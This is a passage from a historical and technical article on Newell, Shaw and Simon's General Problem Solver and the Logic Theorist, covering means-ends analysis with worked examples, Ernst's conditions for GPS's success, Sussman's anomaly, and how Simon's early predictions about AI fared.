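# The General Problem Solver and the Expectation That a Few General Methods Would Suffice

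## Problem solving as search, and the program built on it

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was a computer program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957 and that Newell and George Ernst, a doctoral student, continued until 1969. Its makers wanted one program that could tackle many kinds of problem with the same small set of methods. Someone would describe a task by giving a starting situation, a goal and the permitted moves, and GPS would apply its methods to look for a solution. It grew out of the Logic Theorist, an earlier program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Both programs treat problem solving as a search through possibilities, and intelligent problem solving as a search that examines very few of them. AI researchers still use much of the vocabulary that goes with this idea.

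### A puzzle with 27 positions

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements, because each disk can be on any of the three pegs and size determines the order on each peg. Each arrangement is a *state*, and a legal move, which turns one state into another, is an *operator*. The state with all three disks on the third peg is the *goal*. The *problem space* is the set of states that the player can reach from the start by legal moves, here all 27. A solution is a path through this space from the start to the goal, and the shortest one takes seven moves.

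One way to find the path is to try every sequence of moves. Most states allow three moves and none allows more, so there are fewer than 1,500 different sequences of seven moves, and exactly one of them gets the tower across. A computer can check them all in an instant. An *algorithm* is a procedure that is certain to end with a right answer if there is one, and exhaustive search of a finite space is the plainest example. A much better algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi is to move all the disks but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others back on top of it, using the same recipe for each smaller stack. This recipe needs no search, but somebody had to discover it, and it works for little besides this puzzle.

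A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that guides the search without any guarantee. "Prefer moves that put a disk on the third peg, and avoid moves that take one off" is a heuristic for the Tower of Hanoi. With three disks, it picks the right first move but the wrong third move, because the smallest disk has to leave the third peg to make room for the largest. With four disks, its first move is already wrong. Newell and Simon both owed their interest in such rules to the mathematician George Pólya. In *Allen Newell*, his memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) recalls that Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It* introduced him to heuristic as the art of discovery. Newell attended a course Pólya taught at Stanford, which Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) identify in *The Research of Allen Newell* as one on mathematical methods in physical science.

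The case for heuristics rests on how fast problem spaces grow. In the Tower of Hanoi, every extra disk triples the number of states, so ten disks give 59,049, twenty give about 3.5 billion and thirty about 200 trillion. This kind of growth is called the *combinatorial explosion*, and the Tower of Hanoi is a mild case. In logic the possibilities are infinite, because substituting a longer expression into a valid formula always gives another valid formula.

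### The Logic Theorist

Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that did research for the US Air Force. Simon was an organization theorist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and a consultant to RAND, and Shaw was a RAND systems programmer. In the early 1950s Newell and Shaw had made a punched-card calculator print imitation radar maps for an air-defence experiment, which showed them that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. Then Newell heard Oliver Selfridge, of Lincoln Laboratory, describe a running program that learned to recognize letters. By his own account he walked out converted, and committed himself to simulating human thought. (Simon puts the talk in September 1954. Newell, when interviewed by Norberg (1991), in *An Interview with Allen Newell*, remembered mid-November.)

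The group started on chess, turned to geometry in October 1955, and soon afterwards moved to symbolic logic, where they would not have to deal with diagrams. Their problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logical axioms. The theorems of its second chapter are elementary. One states that if p implies not-p, then not-p. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, put the theorems at about the level of high-school geometry.

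A proof fits the search picture easily. The axioms are the starting point, the rules of inference are the operators and the theorem is the goal. The Logic Theorist searched in the opposite direction, from the theorem back towards what it already had, and it had four methods for doing so:

- *Substitution* looks for a known theorem that turns into the wanted one when other expressions replace its variables.
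- *Detachment* applies when the program wants B and already has "A implies B". Proving A is then enough.
- *Forward chaining* applies when the program wants "a implies c" and has "a implies b". It then sets itself "b implies c".
- *Backward chaining* starts from "b implies c" and sets "a implies b" as the new problem.

Detachment and chaining therefore produce new problems of the same kind as the old one. The program kept a list of these and could apply all its methods to each, so a network of subproblems grew as it worked. When it tried to prove "p implies p", substitution failed because it found no similar theorem to substitute into. Detachment led to the subproblem of proving plain "p", which cannot be proved. Through chaining, the program then found the known theorem "p implies (p or p)", which left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, and that is an axiom.

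The Logic Theorist's heuristics limited what it tried. Suppose it had to derive "r implies (r or r)" from the axiom "p implies (q or p)". It worked back from the target, whose first variable alone shows that r must replace p, whereas a crude search would generate substitutions in a fixed order until one matched. It also computed a rough description of every theorem in its memory and attempted substitution only in those whose descriptions resembled the problem's, about one in ten.

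Before the program ran on a computer, Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students simulated it, each acting as one component. It produced its first proof on a computer, RAND's JOHNNIAC, in August 1956. In the main experiment the team gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order, storing each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. For theorem 2.85, later in the chapter, the program found a shorter proof than the published one. Simon showed this to Russell, who was delighted.

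Newell and colleagues estimated that their best exhaustive algorithm would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. They were comparing the program only with their own algorithm, and the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a far faster one. Their other experiments show that the program's 38 proofs depended heavily on the order in which it was given the theorems. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory. It failed with only the axioms, but succeeded in fifteen minutes when theorem 2.03 was added. Having more theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with every earlier theorem available, because the program tried so many lines of reasoning that led nowhere, and about 15 minutes with just the axioms and one well-chosen theorem.

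For seventy years the figure of 38 rested on the team's own report. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, describe an attempt to check it. Moews transcribed the 1956 program listing, which had probably never run on a machine, and repaired it. One routine, for example, looped forever because it replaced a variable with an expression containing the same variable. He then gave the repaired program the same 52 theorems, with all the earlier ones available whether or not it had proved them, and it proved 40. A teaching version from 1963 proved 33, plus two doubtful cases. An exact match was unlikely because the team seems never to have published the time and memory limits of the JOHNNIAC runs, but the results make the old figure believable. In May 1956 Newell and Simon had written that, judging by hand simulation, the program would prove the theorems of the chapter, but it failed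 to prove roughly a quarter of the first 52.

### From logic to any task

The Logic Theorist's four methods would not help with a chess position or a sliding-tile puzzle. Detachment and chaining are rules of logic run backwards, and the similarity test counted things like variables and argument places. But the group had come to logic more or less by accident, as their third choice after chess and geometry, and they were interested in thinking in general. Newell and colleagues expected the program that describes a person doing mathematics to resemble the one that describes the same person choosing a chess move. They argued that there could be no theory of human problem solving if every task had to be treated separately. Simon similarly describes their programming languages as tools for finding general mechanisms that would work across a range of domains, given a definition of each domain.

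Early in 1957 the group began asking subjects to think aloud while solving logic problems. That summer, during a workshop at Carnegie, Newell and Simon derived means-ends analysis from the transcript of a single subject. They built GPS around this procedure, which compares the present situation with the goal and chooses an operator that reduces the difference. One person working on one kind of problem is a narrow base for a general theory, though nothing in the procedure is specific to logic.

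The first description of GPS dates from the same year. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is a fuller account, 30 pages long and dated 30 December. RAND issued the report in February 1959 with Shaw as co-author, according to Bitsavers' *Index of /pdf/rand/ipl*, an online archive of RAND's scanned papers. The three presented it that year at an international conference on information processing. By July, the trade press had printed an article by all three on GPS (Berkeley Enterprises, 1959). Newell and Simon's "GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought" followed in April 1961 and also appeared in a Munich volume on learning automata.

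*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents the version of February 1963, one of several since 1957. Ernst then studied how many kinds of problem the program could accept, and finished his Carnegie thesis on the question in 1966. He and Newell published a conference paper on representation the next year, according to the bibliography at HOPL, an online history of programming languages. The thesis became *GPS* (Ernst and Newell, 1969), a 297-page book and the last major publication on the program by the people who built it.

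The group did this work on very small machines. JOHNNIAC performed about 15,000 operations a second. Its fast memory held 4,096 words of 40 bits, about 20 kilobytes, and slower magnetic drums held another 9,216 words. The group stored expressions as lists, and each element took up a whole word, so the program, the theorems and the growing network of subproblems had to share a few thousand words. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi has 6,561 states, more than the number of words in the fast memory. The team dropped the third version of its programming language, the Information Processing Language (IPL), soon after writing it because it used too much memory.

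The best evidence of which computers ran GPS is the language it was written in. While the program was being developed, between 1957 and 1959, RAND was using the fourth version of IPL, which ran on JOHNNIAC. GPS-2-2 was written in the fifth version, IPL-V, which first ran on an IBM 650 in early 1958 and later on various other computers, including the IBM 7094. The 7094 was a large scientific machine of the early 1960s whose main memory held 32,768 words of 36 bits, or about 147 kilobytes, at most a tenth of the size of a single photograph on a present-day phone. Nobody has yet rerun GPS as Moews reran the Logic Theorist. Moews and Shrager name it as a target, but the search for its complete source code was still under way in 2026.

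### Two purposes

GPS was intended from the beginning both to solve problems and to be a theory of how people solve them. Its designers meant "theory" literally, holding that a program that produces a piece of behaviour explains it, much as a differential equation describes an electrical circuit. One could test the explanation by comparing the program's printed steps with what a person says while thinking aloud. They had built the Logic Theorist mainly to prove theorems and compared it with people only afterwards, but for GPS they started with transcripts of people thinking aloud.

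Solving problems and modelling how people solve them call for different evidence, and sometimes the same fact counts against a program in one role and for it in the other. The Logic Theorist's sensitivity to the order of its problems is a weakness in a theorem prover, but Newell and colleagues counted it in the program's favour, since people also do better when easier results come first and when given a hint. Similarly, a version of GPS that went wrong where students do would be a success for a psychologist and a disappointment for anyone who needed the answer. The expectation that a few general methods would suffice concerns problem solving, so GPS appears here mostly as a problem solver, and the psychology comes in where it shaped the program.

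## Means-ends analysis, step by step

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, introduce means-ends analysis with the example of a parent who has to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the desired one is distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent needs one. The difference is now one of communication, which a telephone can remove. At each step, the parent identifies a difference, finds a means of removing it, and then turns to whatever that means requires.

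To work this way, a program must be able to detect differences between the current situation and the desired one. Each operator must also change some features and leave others alone, so that one can classify operators by the differences they remove. Finally, some differences must be harder to remove than others. GPS tries to remove the hardest difference first, even if this introduces new ones, provided they are easier to remove.

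### Three kinds of goal

Newell and colleagues use the word *object* for what the Tower of Hanoi example called a state, such as a position in a puzzle or a logical expression. GPS has three kinds of goal:

- *Transform* one object into another.
- *Reduce* a particular difference between two objects.
- *Apply* an operator to an object.

Many operators come as a pair of forms. "A and B becomes B and A" has the input form "A and B" and the output form "B and A", where A and B stand for any expressions. Each kind of goal has its own method, and the methods call one another:

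```
TRANSFORM a into b
    match a against b, looking for the hardest differences first
    if a and b are identical: succeed
    d = the first difference
    REDUCE d between a and b, which gives a new object c
    TRANSFORM c into b

REDUCE d between a and b
    if d is no easier than the difference in the
      nearest REDUCE goal above this one: fail
    for each operator q that the table connects with d:
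        APPLY q to a
        if this gives a new object: return it
    fail

APPLY q to a
    TRANSFORM a into the input form of q
    return the output form of q
```

If a step fails, GPS goes back to an earlier goal that still has an untried operator. GPS works by replacing a goal with a set of easier goals. Newell and colleagues point out that this idea is less obvious than it looks, since none of the chess and checkers programs of the time made essential use of it. The rejection test at the top of Reduce is meant to keep the subgoals easier. Without it, GPS could try to remove one difference in order to remove another of the same kind, and repeat this forever.

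### The differences and the table

The three methods contain nothing about logic or any other subject. For GPS to work on logic, its makers had to supply a list of operators, a list of differences in order of difficulty, and a table of the operators that affect each difference.

For logic there were twelve rules and six kinds of difference, here from hardest to easiest, each with one rule that affects it:

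| Kind of difference | Example | A rule that affects it |
|---|---|---|
| A variable appears in only one expression | "P or P" and "P or Q" | Rule 9: A becomes "A or X", for any X |
| A variable appears a different number of times | "P and Q" and "(P and Q) implies Q" | Rule 3: "A or A" becomes A |
| Sign | Q and not-Q | Rule 5: "A or B" becomes "not (not-A and not-B)" |
| Connective | "P implies Q" and "P or Q" | Rule 6: "A implies B" becomes "not-A or B" |
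| Grouping | "P or (Q or R)" and "(P or Q) or R" | Rule 4 moves the brackets |
| Position | "P and R" and "R and P" | Rule 1 swaps the two sides |

A missing variable counts as a harder difference than a surplus one, and any difference in the whole expression is harder than any difference in one of its parts. So a connective difference is harder than a position difference at the same level, but a connective difference inside the left half is easier than a position difference between the two halves. The proof below depends on this ordering.

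### The sixteen-goal proof

The problem is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into the target, "(Q or P) and R". In the table, L1 is the starting expression, and L2 to L4 are the expressions GPS derives from it.

| Goal | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform L1 into the target | Position difference: R is on the left instead of the right |
| 2 | Reduce the position difference | Chooses rule 1 |
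| 3 | Apply rule 1 to L1 | Rule 1 needs the form "A and B" |
| 4 | Transform L1 into "A and B" | Fits, with A = R. Produces L2, "(not-P implies Q) and R" |
| 5 | Transform L2 into the target | Connective difference in the left part: "implies" instead of "or" |
| 6 | Reduce the connective difference | Chooses rule 5 |
| 7 | Apply rule 5 to the left part of L2 | Rule 5 needs the form "A or B" |
| 8 | Transform the left part of L2 into "A or B" | Connective difference: "implies" instead of "or" |
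| 9 | Reduce this connective difference | Rejects the goal, as no easier than goal 6. Returns to goal 6 and chooses rule 6 |
| 10 | Apply rule 6 to the left part of L2 | Rule 6 needs the form "A implies B" |
| 11 | Transform the left part of L2 into "A implies B" | Fits, with A = not-P. Produces L3, "(P or Q) and R" |
| 12 | Transform L3 into the target | Position difference in the left part |
| 13 | Reduce the position difference | Chooses rule 1 |
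| 14 | Apply rule 1 to the left part of L3 | Rule 1 needs the form "A or B" |
| 15 | Transform the left part of L3 into "A or B" | Fits, with A = P. Produces L4, "(Q or P) and R" |
| 16 | Transform L4 into the target | Identical, so the proof is complete |

The finished proof has only three steps: rule 1, rule 6 and rule 1 again. In goal 11, rule 6 strictly gives "not-not-P or Q", and the double negation cancels. Goals 7 to 9 are a false start. GPS picked rule 5 because the table lists it under connective differences, but applying rule 5 to an "implies" expression requires first turning "implies" into "or", which is the change rule 5 was meant to make. The rejection test stopped this after one round.

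GPS usually makes more than one false start. Newell and colleagues say that lack of space forced their examples to follow the correct path, so they do not properly convey the amount of trial and error. They give a longer example from trigonometry, a proof that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1, which took 33 goals. GPS began by rewriting tan as 1/cot, which postponed the work because it then had to eliminate cot. It tried algebraic simplification four times, and nothing changed. A student who knows to turn everything into sines and cosines would skip most of this. Newell and colleagues thought that GPS would have to learn such rules for each subject, and that it had followed this one only in a cumbersome way.

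The 1963 version, GPS-2-2, solved the same logic problem in ten goals, six fewer than the earlier version. Newell's guide to the program explains the difference. GPS-2-2 checks an operator's input form as part of the Apply method and sets up a subgoal only if it meets a serious obstacle. Before it tries a rule, it also tests whether the rule's main connective fits the expression, so rule 5 never became a goal. Other additions keep the program from going in circles. It compares each new goal with all the earlier ones and each new expression with those it has already derived, and it stops at a fixed depth or after a fixed number of cycles. This bookkeeping used a lot of memory. A single goal took up 100 to 150 words, so the 16,000 words of working space could hold at most about 160 goals before the program had to move some to slower storage. GPS-2-2 ran through 35,592 cycles of its programming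 language before it even began searching for this three-step proof, mainly to read in and convert the problem.

### How it differs from other ways of searching

Exhaustive search cannot finish even its first round in this logic, because rule 9 allows adding "or X" for any expression X, which gives infinitely many moves from every expression. GPS still searches, but selectively, considering only the rules that the table connects with the current difference. UT Austin's course notes describe GPS as a generalized state-space search and say only that the differences will "hopefully" give it direction.

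*Hill climbing* scores every state and always moves to the neighbouring state with the best score. The rule of thumb that favours the third peg in the Tower of Hanoi is a simple case, and it goes wrong at the third move. Means-ends analysis gets this move right if the differences are ranked by disk size, with the largest disk hardest. The largest disk is on the wrong peg, and it can move to the third peg only when the other two disks are on the middle peg. The middle-sized disk therefore has to go to the middle peg, which requires the smallest disk to be on the third peg. So the first move puts the smallest disk on the third peg, and the second puts the middle-sized disk on the middle peg. The third move takes the smallest disk off the third peg and puts it on top of the middle-sized one. This lowers the hill climber's score, but GPS would do it because the largest disk's move requires it.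 The same procedure goes on to finish the puzzle in the minimum of seven moves.

Means-ends analysis is harder to distinguish from *working backwards*. The Logic Theorist started at the theorem, and each backward step gave it a new expression to prove. In the sixteen-goal proof, GPS changes the starting expression, so L1 to L4 run forwards. But it still chooses what to do by working backwards from the target to a difference, then to an operator, and then to the form that operator needs. GPS-2-2 kept separate lists for expressions derived from the start and from the target, so it could record backward steps, but it took none in its run on this problem.

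Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so GPS had another method, *planning*, to compensate. Planning strips the problem of detail, solves the simpler version, and uses that solution as a guide to the full one. In logic, GPS dropped the connectives, the signs and the order of the symbols. Means-ends analysis failed on one problem, which was to get from "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" to "not (not-Q and P)". The simplified problem was to get from (PR)(QR) to (PQ). GPS found several abstract solutions, one of which was to take the left part, take the right part and chain the two together through R. That plan worked when GPS applied it to the full problem, and the whole solution took 25 goals. An earlier plan in the same run had looked just as good in the abstract but was impossible to carry out. The makers acknowledged that such plans wasted time, but still thought the method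 very powerful because several short searches take far less work than one long one.

### When GPS is sure to succeed

Means-ends analysis does not guarantee a solution. In *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS*, Ernst (1969) built a formal model of the program and asked what kind of task GPS would be certain to solve. In essence, it must be possible to order the differences so that removing a later one never restores an earlier one. GPS can then remove them from hardest to easiest without redoing any work.

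The Tower of Hanoi meets this condition. When the disks are ranked by size, moving a small disk never disturbs a larger one already in place, and clearing the way for any disk involves moving only smaller disks. Once the largest disk reaches its target peg, it stays there, and the remaining problem is a tower with one fewer disk.

GPS's version of the logic task does not meet the condition. GPS ranks sign differences as harder than connective differences, but rule 5, which it uses to change a connective, also flips the sign of the whole expression. An operator for an easier difference can therefore bring back a harder one. GPS still solved the problem above, which is possible because Ernst's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When they are not met, GPS may succeed or fail, and one has to run it to find out how often it does either.

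### Three blocks

The standard example of what goes wrong is Sussman's anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who worked on it at MIT in the early 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on a table. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The goal has two parts, getting A onto B and getting B onto C.

If the program first tries to put A on B, it moves C off A onto the table and then puts A on B. To put B on C, it must then take A off B, which undoes its earlier work. If it starts by putting B on C instead, it needs only one move, because both blocks are clear. But A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and to free it the program must take B off C again.

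The shortest solution is to put C on the table, B on C and A on B. The first move is needed for A, the second deals with B, and the third returns to A. A program that finishes one part of the goal before starting the next cannot find this solution, whichever part it takes first. INFLIBNET's *Problems with GSP and introduction to Plan Space Planning*, Indian course material on a later planning method, describes a planner that tries the parts of a goal in every possible order and keeps the best result, but this does not help with these blocks.

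How much damage this does depends on whether the program detects it. A short Lisp imitation of GPS on the website of LaBRI, a computing laboratory in Bordeaux, achieves its goals one after another and reports success without checking that the earlier ones still hold. On the three blocks, such a program can report a solution while A is on the table. The real GPS compares the complete object with the complete goal after every change, so it would detect that A was no longer on B. Putting A back would then complete the tower in five moves instead of three. But taking A off B recreates an earlier arrangement, with all three blocks on the table, and GPS-2-2's check for repeated objects would flag it.

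In Ernst's terms, neither order of the two differences works. Whether GPS first removes "A is not on B" or "B is not on C", removing the other restores it. But the finished tower also has C on the table, which can be listed as a third difference. If C's place is ranked hardest, then B's, then A's, GPS moves C to the table, puts B on C and puts A on B, and no step undoes an earlier one. The blocks, the operators and the three methods are the same as before, so whether GPS gets into trouble here depends on which differences somebody listed and how they ranked them. In *A Theory for the Complete Mechanization of a GPS-Type Problem Solver* (1977), Banerji and Ernst were still looking for a way to have the machine do that work.

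## The claim that a few general methods would suffice

GPS could not work on the three blocks until someone had listed the differences and ranked them. Its makers knew that every new task would need some such preparation, but they expected it to stay small. The *general-methods claim* is the expectation that a few methods, the same for every task, would yield general intelligence once someone added a short description of each task.

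This claim can mean three things. *Sufficiency* is the view that intelligence requires only the methods and the short descriptions, with no further kinds of mechanism. *Widening* is a research plan to extend one program to more and more tasks. The *timetable* is the prediction that machines will soon match the range of human thought. People can accept any of these without the others. A sceptic might widen GPS to find out where it breaks, and a believer in sufficiency might expect the work to take a century. The timetable could come true through thousands of specialised programs with no method in common.

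The argument for the claim has four steps:

1. Solving a problem is a search through a space.
2. A few methods, the same for every task, can control that search.
3. What differs between tasks fits in a short description.
4. So general intelligence is a matter of extending the program, and this will take years rather than generations.

Most of this comes from the article by Newell, Shaw and Simon that Berkeley Enterprises printed in July 1959. The dates come from a speech Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to planning and management. Simon and Newell published the speech as their joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

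### The argument, step by step

Newell and colleagues described several different activities as search. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. When someone writes a computer program, an object is the content of the computer's memory and an operator is an instruction that changes it. This last example covers almost anything, because a computer does everything by changing its memory. But describing a task as search does not make it easier. JOHNNIAC's fast memory alone had 2 to the power of 163,840 possible states, a number with more than 49,000 digits.

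Search also needs a goal that one can check. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces much of the speech in which Simon and Newell announced that computers could now begin to solve *ill-structured* problems, meaning those that nobody could both state in numbers and solve by a known and feasible computation. Such a problem might depend on words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, or have a vague goal, as when someone judges the quality of an educational system, or lack a workable algorithm. They offered the Logic Theorist as evidence. It works on symbols instead of numbers and manages without an algorithm, but its goal is always exact, since a proof either reaches the theorem or does not. It is therefore no evidence that computers can solve problems with vague goals, and GPS cannot begin until it has a definite goal to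 compare with the present situation.

The idea that a few methods can control every search rests on the separation of GPS's methods from the definitions for each subject. Newell and colleagues counted only the methods, with their general vocabulary, as GPS proper, and they called the program general because of "this factorization of problem-solving heuristics from subject matter". Their evidence was that the same methods worked in logic and trigonometry. This was progress after the Logic Theorist. Still, both subjects consist of rewriting formulas according to fixed rules, and the differences defined for trigonometry were those for logic with two left out.

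Newell and colleagues wrote that "GPS is given very little information about a task environment", but some of that information took the form of programs. For trigonometry, they built the freedom to reorder and regroup terms into the routines that handle expressions, which is why they could drop two of the differences. One of the nine operators was itself a procedure that applied a set of algebraic identities from the innermost part of an expression outwards. Instead of using a table, as it did for logic, GPS had to compare the expression with what each operator would produce. Newell and colleagues made all these choices knowing what trigonometry problems look like, so the description was short partly because they had already done some of the thinking.

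Newell, Shaw and Simon did not expect a short description of a subject to be enough for good performance. They thought that, beyond a certain point, GPS would use most of its heuristics to discover special rules for each subject, such as the one about sines and cosines. The argument therefore depends on learning, because people can keep the description short only if the program finds the rest by itself. In 1959, they could point to only one narrow example of learning, a program that would work out which operators affect which differences by comparing the two sides of each rule. They thought it would not be difficult to write.

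In the 1957 speech, Simon declared that the world had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". As evidence he mentioned a program by Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letters A and O apart, the Logic Theorist, a program that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one that played checkers fairly well, several that played chess at a basic level, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. If the list kept growing, it might support his timetable, but it does not show that a few methods suffice, because each task had needed its own program. The rest of his argument does not imply a date, because it leaves open how long the searches would take.

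### How firmly its makers held it

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that it was irresponsible to apply words like "think" and "learn" to machines without carefully defining them. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. So one cannot excuse the speech as loose metaphor. Simon did warn his audience that his assertions were very strong and that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

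The 1959 GPS article is much more cautious. Newell and colleagues said that GPS needed additional goals and methods. In chess, for example, features of a position such as control of the centre matter more than its differences from some target, and solving an equation requires a method for isolating the unknown. They saw only "some hope" that GPS could manage the common-sense thinking of daily life. Writing as psychologists in their 1958 paper on human problem solving, they had been stricter still, saying that a program, taken as a theory, describes one organism in one class of situations and must be modified when either changes.

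In 1959, Newell, Shaw and Simon were committed to widening the range of problems the General Problem Solver could handle, and they hoped that a few general methods would suffice. The timetable came from a speech under Newell's and Simon's names, not Shaw's.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon rejected the idea that intelligence has a single source. They said that there is no "intelligence principle", just as there is no vital principle that explains life. They did defend another sufficiency claim, the *physical symbol system hypothesis*, which holds that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". But by "sufficient" they meant that people could organize any such machine, if it was large enough, to be intelligent. This puts no limit on how many methods or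 how much knowledge the machine may need, so the hypothesis could be true even if a few general methods were inadequate.

### Minsky's five problems and McCarthy's stated facts

Marvin Minsky of MIT surveyed the field in the same period and came to a different view of what it needed. His *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) divided the problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He agreed that a machine can in principle solve any well-defined problem by trying all the possibilities. But he put the number of move choices in a full search at about 10^40 for checkers and 10^120 for chess, and said the chess search would take impossibly long even on a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy.

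The other four areas are ways around this. With pattern recognition, the machine identifies the kind of situation it faces and uses each method only where it is appropriate. Learning uses earlier experience to direct the search, and planning replaces the original search with a smaller and better one. Induction covers Minsky's broader ideas about how a machine might come to behave intelligently.

GPS already combined search with a form of planning, so Minsky and the GPS team had much in common. But he doubted that "any one simple mechanism" would be enough for an efficient and general problem solver. His example was hill climbing, which needs a landscape where small steps bring small improvements. He thought the landscapes of difficult problems are often mostly flat, with a few sudden jumps, so a climber wanders without learning anything. He thought an intelligent machine would probably need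 a variety of mechanisms in hierarchies, an idea he later developed into a theory of the mind. His doubt about hill climbing does not by itself refute means-ends analysis, which can handle some cases where hill climbing fails. But he thought any powerful program would have to choose among many methods, and GPS had only a handful.

Minsky was also optimistic. He believed the world was about to enter an era that intelligent machines would strongly influence and quite possibly dominate. Unlike Simon, he declined to guess what would happen when.

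John McCarthy, then also at MIT, proposed a program called the *advice taker* in "Programs with Common Sense", a paper for a November 1958 conference at Teddington, near London, published in 1959. Like GPS, the program would rely on a general procedure, but it would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, and the single procedure would draw conclusions from them until it derived an instruction to act. McCarthy's example resembles the nursery-school story. Someone is sitting at a desk at home, the car is at home too, and the person wants to get to the airport. Where GPS would look for an operator that reduces distance, the advice taker would deduce that the person can walk to the car and drive it to the airport. To do this, it would need sentences stating facts that people rarely mention, such as that one can walk from place to place at home.

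McCarthy, like the GPS team, wanted one procedure for all tasks. But his advice taker would draw on a stock of facts that could keep growing, and people would improve it by telling it more. He also wanted to state the heuristics as sentences, whereas in the Logic Theorist they were built into the program. In his plan, the task description, previously short, would become the main part of the work. This was only a proposal, and it left open how the program would find the relevant facts among thousands of others, which is again a search problem.

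In a letter that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Simon recalled that McCarthy and Minsky "had no glimpse of heuristic search" and had started from formal logic instead. His account may be fair to their earliest work, but it does not fit Minsky's survey, which starts with search.

These disagreements seem to have had little immediate effect. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated the dispute over power and generality to 1965–1975 and the one over search and knowledge to 1965–1980. For the decade before 1965 he listed other disputes, such as heuristics versus algorithms and symbols versus numbers. He warned that the dates were rough and that he had taken sides in some of the disputes.

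### Four predictions for 1967

Simon's speech included four predictions for the ten years ending in November 1967. Almost thirty years later, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a post to an internet mailing list, compared them with what had happened.

The best-known prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. AGIRecord, a website that lists AI forecasts, puts the strongest programs of 1968 well below master level but gives no ratings. IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on very fast search, beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997. The match was not for an official title, but Kasparov was widely considered the best human player, so it is reasonable to say the prediction came true about thirty years late.

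Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The closest case Sullivan could think of was from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that all Robbins algebras are Boolean, a problem that had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years. But Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s, so the program proved the theorem but did not discover it. The Logic Theorist's shorter proof of theorem 2.85 doesn't count either, since the theorem was already known.

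By the same deadline, a computer was supposed to write music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon had some reason for confidence, since a judge he considered competent had told him that the Illinois computer's music was aesthetically interesting. Sullivan knew of no music that fit the prediction and hoped that somebody else on the list did. The prediction doesn't specify how many critics would have to agree, or how warmly, so it is hard to say when it came true, if it did.

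The prediction about psychology was that most theories would be computer programs, or at least "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". By 1967 this had clearly not happened. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been among the first to take up the idea. Its annual reports from the 1960s include few papers on computer simulation, and as late as 1969 it was running no simulations of thinking. One reason was that the centre's computer needed so much debugging and maintenance, which took up 56 of the 83 hours it was in use in an average week in 1965–66.

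Even in Simon's own department, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit felt pushed and kept to behaviourism. The idea of the mind as a computer spread in the late 1970s, when psychologists got computers of their own. Whether "most theories" met the prediction depends on how broadly one reads "qualitative statements", a phrase that could cover nearly any theory that describes thinking as information processing.

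The predictions about chess, theorems and psychology all missed their deadline, and no one has shown that the one about music met it. Simon disagreed with this kind of scoring. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in an equivalent position, he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). The predictions pointed in the right direction on chess and, in part, on theorems, but the successes that can be dated took almost forty years rather than the ten given in the speech.

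### Any work a man can do

In the 1960s Simon made a broader forecast that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do". Its date is uncertain, because AGIRecord attributes the sentence to Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, while AIWS.net, in *This week in The History of AI*, attributes it to Simon (1960), *The New Science of Management Decision*. The deadline was therefore 1985 or 1980. The forecast failed on either date, since no machine in 1985 could do every kind of human work, or even the office work that Simon knew best.

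This forecast goes well beyond the argument for GPS. "Any work" includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, which require seeing and handling things. GPS started from a problem that somebody had already written down as objects, operators and differences. Even if its methods could have solved every problem in that form, a machine would still have needed a way to describe a leaking pipe in those terms.

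## What "general" meant, and the problems GPS was given

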